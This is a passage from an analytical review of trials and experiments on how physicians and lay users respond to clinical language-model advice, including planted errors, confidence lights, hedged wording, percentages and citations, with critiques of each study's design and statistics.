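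A hospital could test the score on its own clinicians' questions, but this takes a lot of work. If 2% of high-confidence answers were wrong, experts would have to grade about 750 of them to estimate that rate to within one percentage point. The hospital would need to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model, the prompt or the document collection.

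## Randomised trials with physicians

A wrong answer from a clinical tool harms nobody if the physician rejects it. The earlier model of human review assumed that physicians catch 70% of the errors they check. Some trials come close to measuring the actual rate by giving physicians deliberately wrong advice.

### How well physicians catch planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could open ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers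 had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians who didn't know which group each response came from scored it on its diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the group with sound advice and 73.3% in the misled group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with sound advice and 76.1% in the misled group.

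These averages include the three cases in which the misled group also had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the misled group lost about 28 points on the other three, where its first-choice diagnosis was right about 62% of the time.

Even 62% is probably too high an estimate of how often physicians caught an error, because some never opened the advice and so could not have caught errors in it. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on the other 30%, they lowered the scores of those who did consult it by about 40 points per case (28 / 0.7).

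The trial had no group without AI, so the 28-point difference combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. For example, if a physician would score 70% on a case alone, 85% with good advice and 57% with bad advice, the good advice would account for 15 of the 28 points and the bad advice for 13. The actual split could be quite different. The trial also can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, because everyone had taken it. It shows only that physicians with this training still made many more mistakes when the advice was wrong.

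*Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, records 50 participants, but the results cover only 44, with 22 physicians in each group. In a sample this small, the six missing people could change the estimate noticeably, though probably not enough to remove a 14-point difference.

Physicians may miss more errors in practice than they did here. Half of the advice given to the misled group was wrong, and someone who spots one bad recommendation is likely to read the next more carefully. A tool that is right 95% of the time gives users much less reason to be suspicious.

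*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists were shown ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten of these were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

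| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These percentages don't carry over to clinical language models, because the AI system was fictitious and its suggestions were ratings on a scale rather than paragraphs with citations. They do suggest that a 70% catch rate is optimistic for a tool its users have come to trust.

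### A traffic light beside the advice

The same group then ran the most direct test so far of whether a displayed confidence signal helps physicians who are using a language model's advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint posted in June, reports a trial with 72 physicians who had also been trained in using AI.

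Every physician evaluated six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a notice of ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, as well as a percentage and a red, orange or green light beside each recommendation. Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning.

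The trial's registry record on ClinicalTrials.Veeva explains how the light was to work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average sets the colour. Red means that the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy. Green requires an average of 100%, and orange covers everything in between. If the benchmark accuracy were 90%, some hypothetical ratings would produce these lights:

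| Three ratings | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |
| 100%, 100%, 95% | 98.3% | Orange |
| 95%, 90%, 95% | 93.3% | Orange |
| 95%, 90%, 60% | 81.7% | Red |

A single rating of 95% prevents a green light, so good advice could often appear in orange. The threshold for red is also odd, because it rises with the benchmark score. If ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy were 95% instead of 90%, the recommendation in the third row would turn red even though confidence in it had not fallen. Comparing stated confidence with a benchmark score makes sense only if the confidence is calibrated, and the tests in the previous section give little reason to assume that.

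The group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the interval includes gains too small to matter. The trial had 72 participants, more than the 50 planned in its registry record. A larger sample normally makes a result more reliable, unless researchers extend the trial because of its early results, and nothing in the record suggests that they did.

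### Where the 7.6 points came from

The gain could come from cases with wrong advice, cases with right advice or both. The preprint's abstract reports only the overall difference, so it does not establish which. This matters a lot for patients, because the trial made half of the advice wrong and a real tool would be wrong much less often. If all six cases counted equally, each of these hypothetical patterns would produce the same result in the trial:

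| Change when advice is wrong | Change when advice is right | Average in the trial (half wrong) | Average if 5% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| +20.2 | −5.0 | +7.6 | −3.7 |

In the first pattern, the signals help physicians catch errors and have no other effect. The second could occur if the signals made physicians think harder about every case or made good advice more persuasive. In the third, the signals also make physicians suspicious of good advice, so a signal that looked helpful in the trial would lower scores in ordinary use.

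The registry record lists the effect for each colour of light as a secondary question, and Qazi and colleagues plan to release the participants' data when the article is published. Either the results by colour or the participants' data could show which pattern is closest to what happened. Until then, the trial supports the claim that the signals improved scores when half of the advice was wrong, but not the stronger claim that they made physicians better at telling right advice from wrong.

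According to the registry, the score is also a composite, covering the quality of the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. A red light might prompt a physician to list more findings against the recommended diagnosis and still accept it. That would raise the score without changing what happens to the patient.

The two Qazi trials made different comparisons, so together they don't show that the signals recovered 7.6 of the 14 points lost to bad advice, or just over half. The 14 points are the gap between a group that saw errors and a group that didn't, while both groups in the later trial saw the same errors. The trials also used different versions of ChatGPT.

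### What the light can't be credited with

The treatment group received the accuracy notice, the percentage and the light together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The notice alone might have produced the whole benefit. A physician who has just been told that ChatGPT gets, say, one benchmark question in ten wrong may read every recommendation more carefully, whatever the light's colour. In that case, a hospital could get the same benefit from one line of text, without three extra model calls for each answer.

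Separating these effects would take at least four groups: neither signal, the notice alone, the light alone, and both. A fifth group could see randomly coloured lights. If random colours helped as much as real ones, the benefit would come from reminding physicians to be careful, not from the information in the light. With 72 physicians, five groups would have had about 14 people each, far too few to detect a difference of a few points.

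The light also shows how three models judged a finished recommendation, rather than ChatGPT's own confidence in its answer. The registry lists GPT-5.1, the model that supplied the recommendations, as one of the raters, so only two of the three are outside models.

This kind of panel has an advantage in the trial that it would not have in a hospital, because the researchers planted the errors. GPT-5.1 was rating text it might never have generated, and it could easily recognise a planted mistake if it knew the right diagnosis. When a model makes an error itself because it lacks the right knowledge or misreads the case, it is more likely to repeat the mistake when it rates the answer. The outside models might make the same mistake too.

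In the cefepime case, if the researchers changed a correct dose to 6,000 mg a day and showed it to the panel with a note that the patient had passed no urine, all three models might give it low ratings. If a tool had instead retrieved the dose table for healthy kidneys and the panel was given the same table, the ratings could be high and the light orange or green. The trial therefore probably tested the light under favourable conditions. With natural errors, the light would probably be worse at separating wrong advice from right (*s* − *f* in the earlier formula), even if physicians responded to it in the same way.

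### When physicians leave good advice unused

The Qazi trials concern physicians who accept too much of a language model's output, but Wu and colleagues, who built the NOHARM benchmark, also ran a randomised study in which physicians accepted too little.

The study recruited 101 generalist physicians in the United States through social media and the mailing lists of academic medical centres. Each physician wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's cases, two under each of three conditions, in a balanced order. In the first, they could use the internet and reference works but no AI. In the second, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4. In the third, they could use anything, including clinical RAG tools. The benchmark's automatic grader scored the resulting 606 plans, 202 for each condition, in the same way as the answers of AI systems.

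Plans scored higher on average under both conditions that allowed AI. The paper calls the gains modest, and the physicians who had AI still scored below the leading models working alone. Physicians sent GPT-5.4 at least one message in 222 (55%) of the 404 cases in which they were allowed to, though they may have used a different AI product in some of the others. Twenty-nine of the 101 physicians never sent it a message. Those who did exchanged 1.8 messages per case on average, and sending more messages was not associated with a higher score.

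The difference was larger when Wu and colleagues compared plans written with AI against plans written without it, regardless of the assigned condition. This comparison is less reliable, as they acknowledge, because the physicians chose when to use AI. More careful physicians may have used it more often, or physicians may have used it for cases that suited it. The comparison by assigned condition avoids this problem but includes physicians who ignored the AI, so it probably understates how much the AI helps those who use it.

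The transcripts also show that physicians often omitted actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested and the experts had rated appropriate. They thought of some appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of the model's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' actual plans or GPT-5.4's advice.

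In the cefepime example from the benchmark, a plan with the right dose and blood tests but no urgent call to a kidney specialist had an F1 of 0.73. Adding one line for the call would have raised the score to 1. If GPT-5.4 had suggested the call and the physician had ignored it, that would be under-reliance. This omission could harm the patient as badly as a wrong dose that the physician accepted.

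Adding every suggestion is still a poor rule for real care. The benchmark's grading penalises omissions heavily, and some of the ignored suggestions were probably things a physician would do without writing them down. The cases were also mostly outpatient problems of low urgency, where an extra test or referral does less harm than it might on a busy ward. Finally, the physicians were using GPT-5.4, a strong model without planted errors, whereas adding every suggestion in the Qazi trials would have meant adding the planted errors too.

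Confidence scores and citations could reduce under-use if they made good advice more persuasive. A physician who hesitates over the call about dialysis might act on it after seeing a guideline that recommends it. But a warning that makes physicians more sceptical of all advice would increase under-use, and a trial that measures only how often physicians reject errors would miss that increase.

### What physicians chose when they could use anything

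In the condition that allowed any resource, physicians used OpenEvidence for 22.3% of their plans and ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and all other external chatbots combined for 19.8%. In a press release publicising these figures, OpenEvidence called the physicians' choices "the most demanding metric of a clinical tool".

With 202 plans, the percentages correspond to about 45 and 40 plans, a lead of about five. Physicians could name several resources for one plan, so the two groups may overlap. The choice doesn't show whether the tool improved their plans, because it reflects what physicians know and like. Wu and colleagues found that only some of the freely chosen resources were associated with higher scores. They didn't assign physicians to those resources, so the association may reflect who chose them. Radiologists in the mammography experiment also relied on a system they had come to trust,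 including when it was wrong.

The study doesn't isolate the value of sources either. The assigned assistant was a general-purpose chatbot, and Wu and colleagues did not evaluate the citations that physicians saw in other tools.

### An assistant that responds to the physician's own answer

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians an unmodified language model. Access to the model did not significantly improve their performance, although the model alone did much better than physicians using it. A later trial reused the same cases and scoring scheme to test a more structured design, which might help if physicians neglect useful suggestions in an ordinary chat window.

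Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, wrote detailed instructions that made GPT-4 work through each case in stages. The physician and the model each give a diagnosis and next steps. The model then writes a summary of where they agree and disagree, with a short critique of every diagnosis, and the physician can discuss it with the model before giving a final answer. This summary is another kind of oversight signal, because it directs the physician's attention to disagreements instead of showing a percentage.

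The trial had 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 27 to see the model's analysis before giving their own and 43 to answer first. These were the average scores:

| Way of working | Average score | Gain over conventional resources (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% | – |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
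| AI first, then physician | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The 6.8-point gain is less secure than its narrow interval suggests. The scores for conventional resources came from the physician-first group's answers before they saw the AI, so the gain compares physicians' first and second attempts at the same case. Some people improve an answer just by looking at it again, and the trial had no group that took a second look without AI. The 9.9-point gain does not have this problem because it compares different, randomly assigned physicians.

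The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher on average, but Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10, so it did not establish which order is better overall. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). But if the model had been wrong more often, seeing its answer first might have been a disadvantage, as it was for the radiologists.

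Recording the physician's first answer shows when advice does harm. In the physician-first group, the score for the diagnosis and next steps rose after the AI's contribution in 52 cases and fell in 12. Nearly one change in five made the answer worse, but 11 of the 12 declines were of one point, while more than half of the improvements were of at least two. The help clearly outweighed the harm on these cases, but the balance would be less favourable with a less accurate model or with errors that can injure someone.

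In a survey after the trial, 96% of one group and 97% of the other agreed that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of possible diagnoses. Because almost all the physicians reported this increase, it was not much of a guide to which of them the AI had helped and which it had misled.

The physician-first design also has a subtle weakness, because the model was told to analyse each case independently but its input already contained the physician's answer. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. All three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 48% of cases when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the model answered first. The model seems to have copied or favoured the physician's diagnoses.

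A physician could easily take such agreement as confirmation. Suppose the physician treating the woman with failing kidneys enters 6,000 mg of cefepime a day and asks for a second opinion. If the model adjusts its answer towards that dose, the summary will show agreement and the physician will have less reason to check the dose. A developer could prevent this with one more model call, by having one copy of the model analyse the case without the physician's answer and a second copy compare the two answers.

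Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to the new way of working, because physicians with conventional resources scored about the same in both trials, as did the model alone. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison between trials, and the physicians in the later one may have been more used to language models. Three quarters of its physician-first group already used generative AI at least occasionally. Everett and colleagues describe their study as exploratory because it used written cases rather than real patients.

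### The missing trial of retrieved sources

None of these trials tests whether citations help. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned physicians to see the same answers with or without citations, or to use the same language model with or without retrieval.

The closest trial is a registered comparison of OpenEvidence with ChatGPT among internal medicine physicians at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and Montefiore Medical Center in New York (Syfrah, 2025). Six graders score the answers without knowing which tool each physician used, and the trial also measures time and the physicians' confidence in their decisions. It finished in December 2025, but the registry record lists no results. The copy of the record on Syfrah, a site that tracks clinical trials, lists 27 participants, while Tundra Space's copy, *Comparing OpenEvidence and GPT-4 for Diagnostic Reasoning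 and Management Decisions*, lists 41.

Even clear results would not show whether the sources made the difference, because the two products differ in more than retrieval and ChatGPT can search the web unless the researchers turn that off. If physicians did better with OpenEvidence, the reason could be that they opened the citations, got better answers or found the page easier to read.

A trial to isolate the effect of citations and confidence scores would show the same answers to four groups of physicians. One group would see the answers alone, one with citations, one with confidence scores, and one with both. Some answers would contain known errors, so that researchers could count separately how often physicians accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

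Such a trial would have to be larger than any described here. Suppose physicians catch 60% of errors without citations and 70% with them. The usual formula for the number of wrong answers needed in each of two groups is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the conventional 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.7, *n* is about 353. If each physician sees three wrong answers, the trial needs about 118 physicians with citations and 118 without, or 236 in total. It would need more if some physicians are consistently more careful than others, because three answers from the same person then provide less information than three from different people. If citations and scores work independently, the same 236 physicians could test both, with about 59 in each of the four groups.

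The kind of error would matter as much as the number of physicians. If the researchers change a dose so that it no longer matches its source, anyone who opens the citation can catch the mistake. If the patient has impaired kidneys and the researchers use a dose copied correctly from a table for healthy kidneys, the citation may make the physician more confident in the wrong dose. A trial with only the first kind of error would probably favour citations, while one with only the second could make them look useless or even dangerous.

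## Experiments on displaying confidence and sources

A trial that isolates the effect of citations or confidence scores would need hundreds of physicians. Researchers have run cheaper experiments on the same question, mostly with members of the public recruited online. These experiments keep the answer fixed and vary what is shown with it, such as a percentage, a hedge, a colour or a link. Some measure only people's stated trust in the answer, which a display can raise without improving their decisions.

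### What readers infer without a score

A physician who sees no confidence score still forms an impression of how sure the tool is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurate such impressions are. The study gave 301 US adults, most without specialist knowledge, 40 exam or trivia questions each, with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's token probabilities.

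The 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' token probabilities did better, at 0.75 to 0.78, so they held useful information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations didn't convey. On the exam questions, participants also thought the models were more accurate than they were. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence. The models therefore got only 50 to 63% right, and people used to more accurate models would naturally guess too high.

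In a second experiment with 179 participants, longer explanations from GPT-3.5 made people more confident in its answers. The long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a statement of certainty. The extra words didn't help participants spot errors, since the AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the version without an explanation.

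In medicine, length may even be a sign that an answer is unsafe. Wijetunga, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Vascular Surgery Cases*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 write plans for 42 invented patients. Each extra word raised the odds that a panel of surgeons and trainees judged the plan unsafe by 0.3%, or about 80% for 200 extra words. The estimate is rough, because fewer than 20 of the 126 plans were unsafe. Longer plans also had more chances to fail, because the panel called a plan unsafe if any single recommendation was dangerous, though one dangerous recommendation is also enough to harm a patient.

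### Hedged wording

The second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues also varied whether the explanation began by saying the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer. People's estimates followed this wording for all three models, even though it was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately than estimates made with ordinary explanations. This result is a simulation, since no participant used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence.

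Decisions did not improve, even in the matched subset. Participants also chose their own answers to the exam questions, and 82% of the time they chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The wording helped participants recognise doubtful answers but did not help them choose better ones.

Whether a model expresses doubt in the first person also seems to matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) summarises an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) on how expressions of uncertainty affect users' reliance on a model. First-person wording ("I'm not sure, but...") made people rely less on the model when it was wrong, while impersonal wording ("there is an uncertainty, but...") was less effective.

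Small differences in phrasing can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases, in a trivia task that used invented answers rather than a model's real output:

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
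| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the exact order is unreliable. Still, "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" came out 32 points apart, though they mean nearly the same thing. The 4% is a bigger worry for a clinical tool, because if a model opens with "I'm not sure" when it has a 60% chance of being right, and physicians respond as these participants did, they will disregard most of its right answers.

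### Percentages

A percentage is more precise than a hedge, but it can make people surer of themselves without making them more accurate. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) analyses 1,161 people who answered ten questions and then had a chance to revise their answers. One group saw a model's answer before revising, and another saw the answer with the model's confidence:

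| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Own confidence before | Own confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.0% | 69.0% | 66.7% | 77.7% |
| Answer and confidence | 62.4% | 69.9% | 68.5% | 84.5% |

The two groups' final accuracy differed by 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. But people who saw the model's confidence ended up overestimating their own accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 8.7 points for those who saw only the answer.

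In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 US health professionals, about 60% of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The participants worked first alone, then with suggestions from an image classifier that was 81% accurate, then with a confidence percentage for each diagnosis, and finally with the suspected tumour marked as well.

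When the classifier's top percentage was below 90%, clinicians trusted the suggestion less than when they saw no percentages (by 0.16 points on a five-point scale), agreed with it less (0.19 points) and took longer to decide. When the top percentage was 90% or more, trust was 0.10 points higher than with no percentages. That difference could be due to chance, although the abstract describes a substantial increase.

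The paper also concludes that high percentages made clinicians less accurate because they relied on the classifier too much, but the published figures probably contain a mistake that undermines this conclusion. Accuracy reportedly fell by a significant 1.5 percentage points with high scores (*p* = 0.020) and by a non-significant 8.7 points with low scores (*p* = 0.675). These numbers imply standard errors of 0.6 and 21 points respectively, which is hardly possible in a single experiment of this kind. If the two *p*-values were swapped, both standard errors would be just under 4 points. The significant drop would then belong to the images with low scores, and the evidence of over-reliance would disappear.

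Even a real drop on low-score images would not show that low scores do harm, because images that are hard for the classifier are probably hard for radiologists too. The clinicians also all went through the stages in the same order, so the effects of the display can't be separated from those of practice and fatigue.

### How a miscalibrated score misleads

An overconfident score is most obviously harmful when it stops people from checking answers. In the earlier example of a poorly calibrated tool, a physician who didn't check the 60 answers marked 95% would expect to miss three errors but would miss nine.

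Scores also matter when the physician and the tool disagree. Suppose physicians are right a share *p* of the time, the tool is right a share *t* of the time, their errors are independent, and one of the two conflicting answers is right. The chance that it is the tool's is:

t(1 − p) / [t(1 − p) + p(1 − t)]

If physicians are right 70% of the time and take the score at face value, two badly calibrated tools would have these effects:

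| | Score shown | Actually right | Chance the tool is right, judging by the score | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident tool | 95% | 60% | 89% | 39% |
| Underconfident tool | 60% | 90% | 39% | 79% |

When physicians disagreed with the overconfident tool, they would switch to its answer and be wrong in 61 of 100 cases, compared with 39 if they had kept their own. When they disagreed with the underconfident tool, they would keep their own answer and be wrong in 79 of 100 cases, compared with 21 if they had switched. The second mistake is easy to overlook because ignoring a tool that reports low confidence seems prudent. But if the tool had correctly recommended a reduced cefepime dose for a woman with kidney failure, ignoring it would result in an overdose.

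Developers can accidentally build a display that understates confidence. Di Scala and colleagues acknowledge that their certainty score, an average of text similarities, tends to be around 0.5 because similarity reaches 1 only when two texts are identical. Physicians who read 0.5 as a 50% chance of being correct would discard good answers, and those who noticed that nearly every answer scored about 0.5 would probably stop looking at the score.

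### Scores for answers, reasoning steps and words

A single confidence score can't show which part of an answer is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether showing more detail helps. Their 192 participants were mostly graduates, and none had medical jobs. Each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which got four right and four wrong.

All participants read the same answers. One group of 48 people saw no uncertainty information. A second group saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the model's argument with a score for each step, and a fourth saw the uncertain words shaded red. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

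| Display | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Shading raised overall agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, but agreement rose for both right and wrong answers, so people did not make more correct decisions. Agreement may have risen because most words in a fluent answer are easy to predict, which leaves most of the text without red shading and makes it look safe. The whole-answer score had the worst results in the table, but the differences in correct decisions were not statistically significant.

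With the diagram, link clicks fell from 56% to 32% and web searches from 34% to 25%. The link figures are doubtful because one of the paper's intervals for link clicks extends above 100%. The researchers suggest that participants used the diagram in place of outside sources. If so, they were relying on the model's own assessment of its weak points, which leaves out any error the model can't detect.

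The whole-answer score and the diagram also lowered people's confidence in their own answers, from 4.25 on a five-point scale to 4.09 and 3.96 respectively, but did not improve their decisions.

The experiment can't show which level of detail is best. The displays differed in both their layout and their method of computing uncertainty, so either could explain the differences in results. The researchers also balanced the questions for the model's correctness and its level of uncertainty. If right and wrong answers were equally likely to come with high uncertainty, the displays carried no information about correctness and couldn't have helped anyone make better decisions.

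The results also depend on how often the model is wrong. If it were right 95% of the time instead of half the time, and people still followed right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, they would decide correctly 86% of the time with shaded words, 81% with no display and 75% with the whole-answer score. Shading would do best of the three because it makes people agree more, which helps when the model is nearly always right. People who accepted every answer without reading it would decide correctly even more often, 95% of the time, but would catch no errors.

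### Answering "I don't know"

When a model declines to answer, the reader doesn't have to interpret a confidence score. Di Scala and colleagues tested several ways to encourage GPT-4.1 and a small Mistral model to abstain. They adapted 30 questions, mostly about trivia, preferences and morals, from the TrustLLM benchmark and paired each question with a relevant text, an incomplete one and an irrelevant one.

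With an ordinary RAG prompt, the models answered "I don't know" 106 times. Asking the models to be honest about their certainty raised this to 124, and adding a similarity score to the prompt raised it to 149. The paper concludes that the simple request alone was enough for its purposes.

The drawback is that when the text was relevant, GPT-4.1 answered only 12 of the 30 questions confidently with the similarity score, compared with 22 with the ordinary prompt. Many of the lost answers may not have warranted confidence, since some questions, such as whether witty jokes are better than slapstick, have no right answer. But a question about a cefepime dose does have one, and if the tool refused to answer it when the right guideline was already in the prompt, the physician would have to search for that guideline.

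The paper provides evidence about how models behave but not about trust, because nobody tested these refusals on users. People might look elsewhere when a tool doesn't answer. They might also conclude that a tool that reports when it can't answer must be right whenever it does, and check those answers less.

### What citations do to trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online in March 2024 and had each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Some participants saw answers without citations, and others saw answers with one or five. The citations were either the top Google results for the finished answer or unrelated links taken from other people's questions.

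Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance, so one citation raised trust about as much as five.

The abstract states that trust rose even when the citations were random, but the detailed results are less clear. Including a citation raised trust by 0.39 points, but using a random one reduced that gain by 0.27, leaving 0.13. Judging by the published standard errors, a gain that small could be due to chance. The analysis also treats ten ratings from the same person as if they came from ten people, which makes all the effects look more certain than they are.

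However, the design also suggests that relevance made little difference to most readers. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants saw its web address only if they moved the mouse over it, which they did for 193 of 1,976 answers (10%). For the other 90%, random and relevant citations looked the same, so relevance could have affected trust only if an earlier question had made the participant suspicious. The paper found no loss of trust on the questions after someone had looked at a random address. Part of the 0.27-point difference may therefore come from chance differences between the people in the two groups.

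Ding and colleagues counted a citation as "checked" when a participant moved the mouse over its number. This revealed only an address, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone read the page. People who checked gave lower ratings, but they chose when to check, so doubt may have led to the check instead of resulting from it. Answers with a checked random citation averaged 7.55, about the same as answers with no citation. Seeing an irrelevant address seems to have cancelled the benefit of having a citation but did not make people distrust the answer.

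Showing more citations led more people to check them. Of the 101 people who saw five citations per answer, 59 checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. Some of this difference may be accidental, because a mouse is more likely to pass over one of five citation numbers than a single one.

The experiment did not include relevant sources that fail to support the claim, which are the kind of citation that matters most in medicine. The "valid" links were only search results for the finished answer, and the researchers did not test whether they supported it. If the answer gave a dose for this woman, a link to a paper about patients on dialysis would have counted as valid.

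Showing some evidence alongside an answer may work better than showing a confidence score alone. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), about 560 people rated the accuracy of genuine answers and of answers with minor or major hallucinations. They were most confident in their ratings of genuine answers and least confident in their ratings of answers with minor hallucinations. This pattern was strongest among people who saw a static set of web search results and weakest in the control group. The search results may have helped people sense that something was wrong, but people can feel unsure about an answer without finding the error in it.

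### Which displays changed decisions

Most of the effects were on trust or confidence:

| Display | Who took part | Effect on trust, confidence or checking | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged wording (Steyvers and colleagues) | 179 lay people | Trust followed the wording | No improvement |
| Percentage beside an answer (*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*) | 1,161 people | Higher confidence in own answer | No clear gain over the answer alone |
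| Percentages for image diagnoses (Rezaeian and colleagues) | 28 clinicians | Low scores reduced trust | Less agreement; effect on accuracy unclear |
| Score for the whole answer (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 96 lay people, half without the display | Lower confidence in own answer | No clear change |
| Score for each step (same experiment) | 96 lay people, half without the display | Lower confidence in own answer, less checking | No clear change |
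| Shaded words (same experiment) | 96 lay people, half without the display | No clear change | More agreement, but no more correct decisions |
| Citations (Ding and colleagues) | 303 lay people | Higher trust | Not measured |
| "I don't know" (Di Scala and colleagues) | Nobody | Not measured | Not measured |

None of these experiments found a clear increase in correct decisions. The traffic-light trial reported higher scores, but for several signals shown together. The formats are hard to rank because the experiments used different models, questions and measures of success. A fair comparison would give three groups the same answers with the same underlying scores, shown as numbers to one group, phrases to another and colours to the third.

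### How far the results apply to clinicians

Lay people's failure to make better decisions is weak evidence against showing scores to physicians. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments could often tell when an answer was doubtful but didn't know the right one. A physician who doubts a cefepime dose can open a drug reference, call a pharmacist or recall a similar patient, so the same warning could be more useful to them.

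It's less certain that expertise protects physicians from superficial cues such as length. Steyvers and colleagues found no evidence that people who rated their knowledge of a subject above 50% judged the model's answers better than those who rated it lower. However, people who rate their knowledge of school physics highly are a poor stand-in for specialists. A kidney specialist would probably reject 6,000 mg a day for a patient who passes no urine, however long or confident the explanation. A physician from another field, who is more likely to need the tool for this question, may judge the answer more as a lay reader would.

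The rates at which participants checked answers are the results least likely to carry over to clinical practice. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants had a search panel beside every answer, no patients waiting and about 24 minutes for the whole study. Many also said they distrusted AI from the start. In the study by Ding and colleagues, participants asked questions out of curiosity and had little to lose from a wrong answer.

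The ultrasound experiment has the right participants, but their task differs from checking a language model's text. A low score may make both a radiologist and a physician reading such text cautious. The radiologist can look at the image again in seconds because it is already on the screen, but the physician has to open a paper and find the relevant passage.

A confidence score for an image also refers to one of three diagnoses, but a score beside a treatment plan might refer to the drug, the dose or the whole plan, and a physician could apply it to the wrong one. Rezaeian and colleagues cite an experiment in which pilots followed an automated system less blindly when they could see its confidence change in real time. A text tool usually shows only a single score, so a physician has no such changes to learn from.

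Citations may well raise trust more in clinical tools than they did in the study by Ding and colleagues, where participants saw only a number. A clinical tool can show the name of a respected journal, which may reassure a physician even when the paper doesn't fit the patient.

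## Use, checking and reported trust in practice

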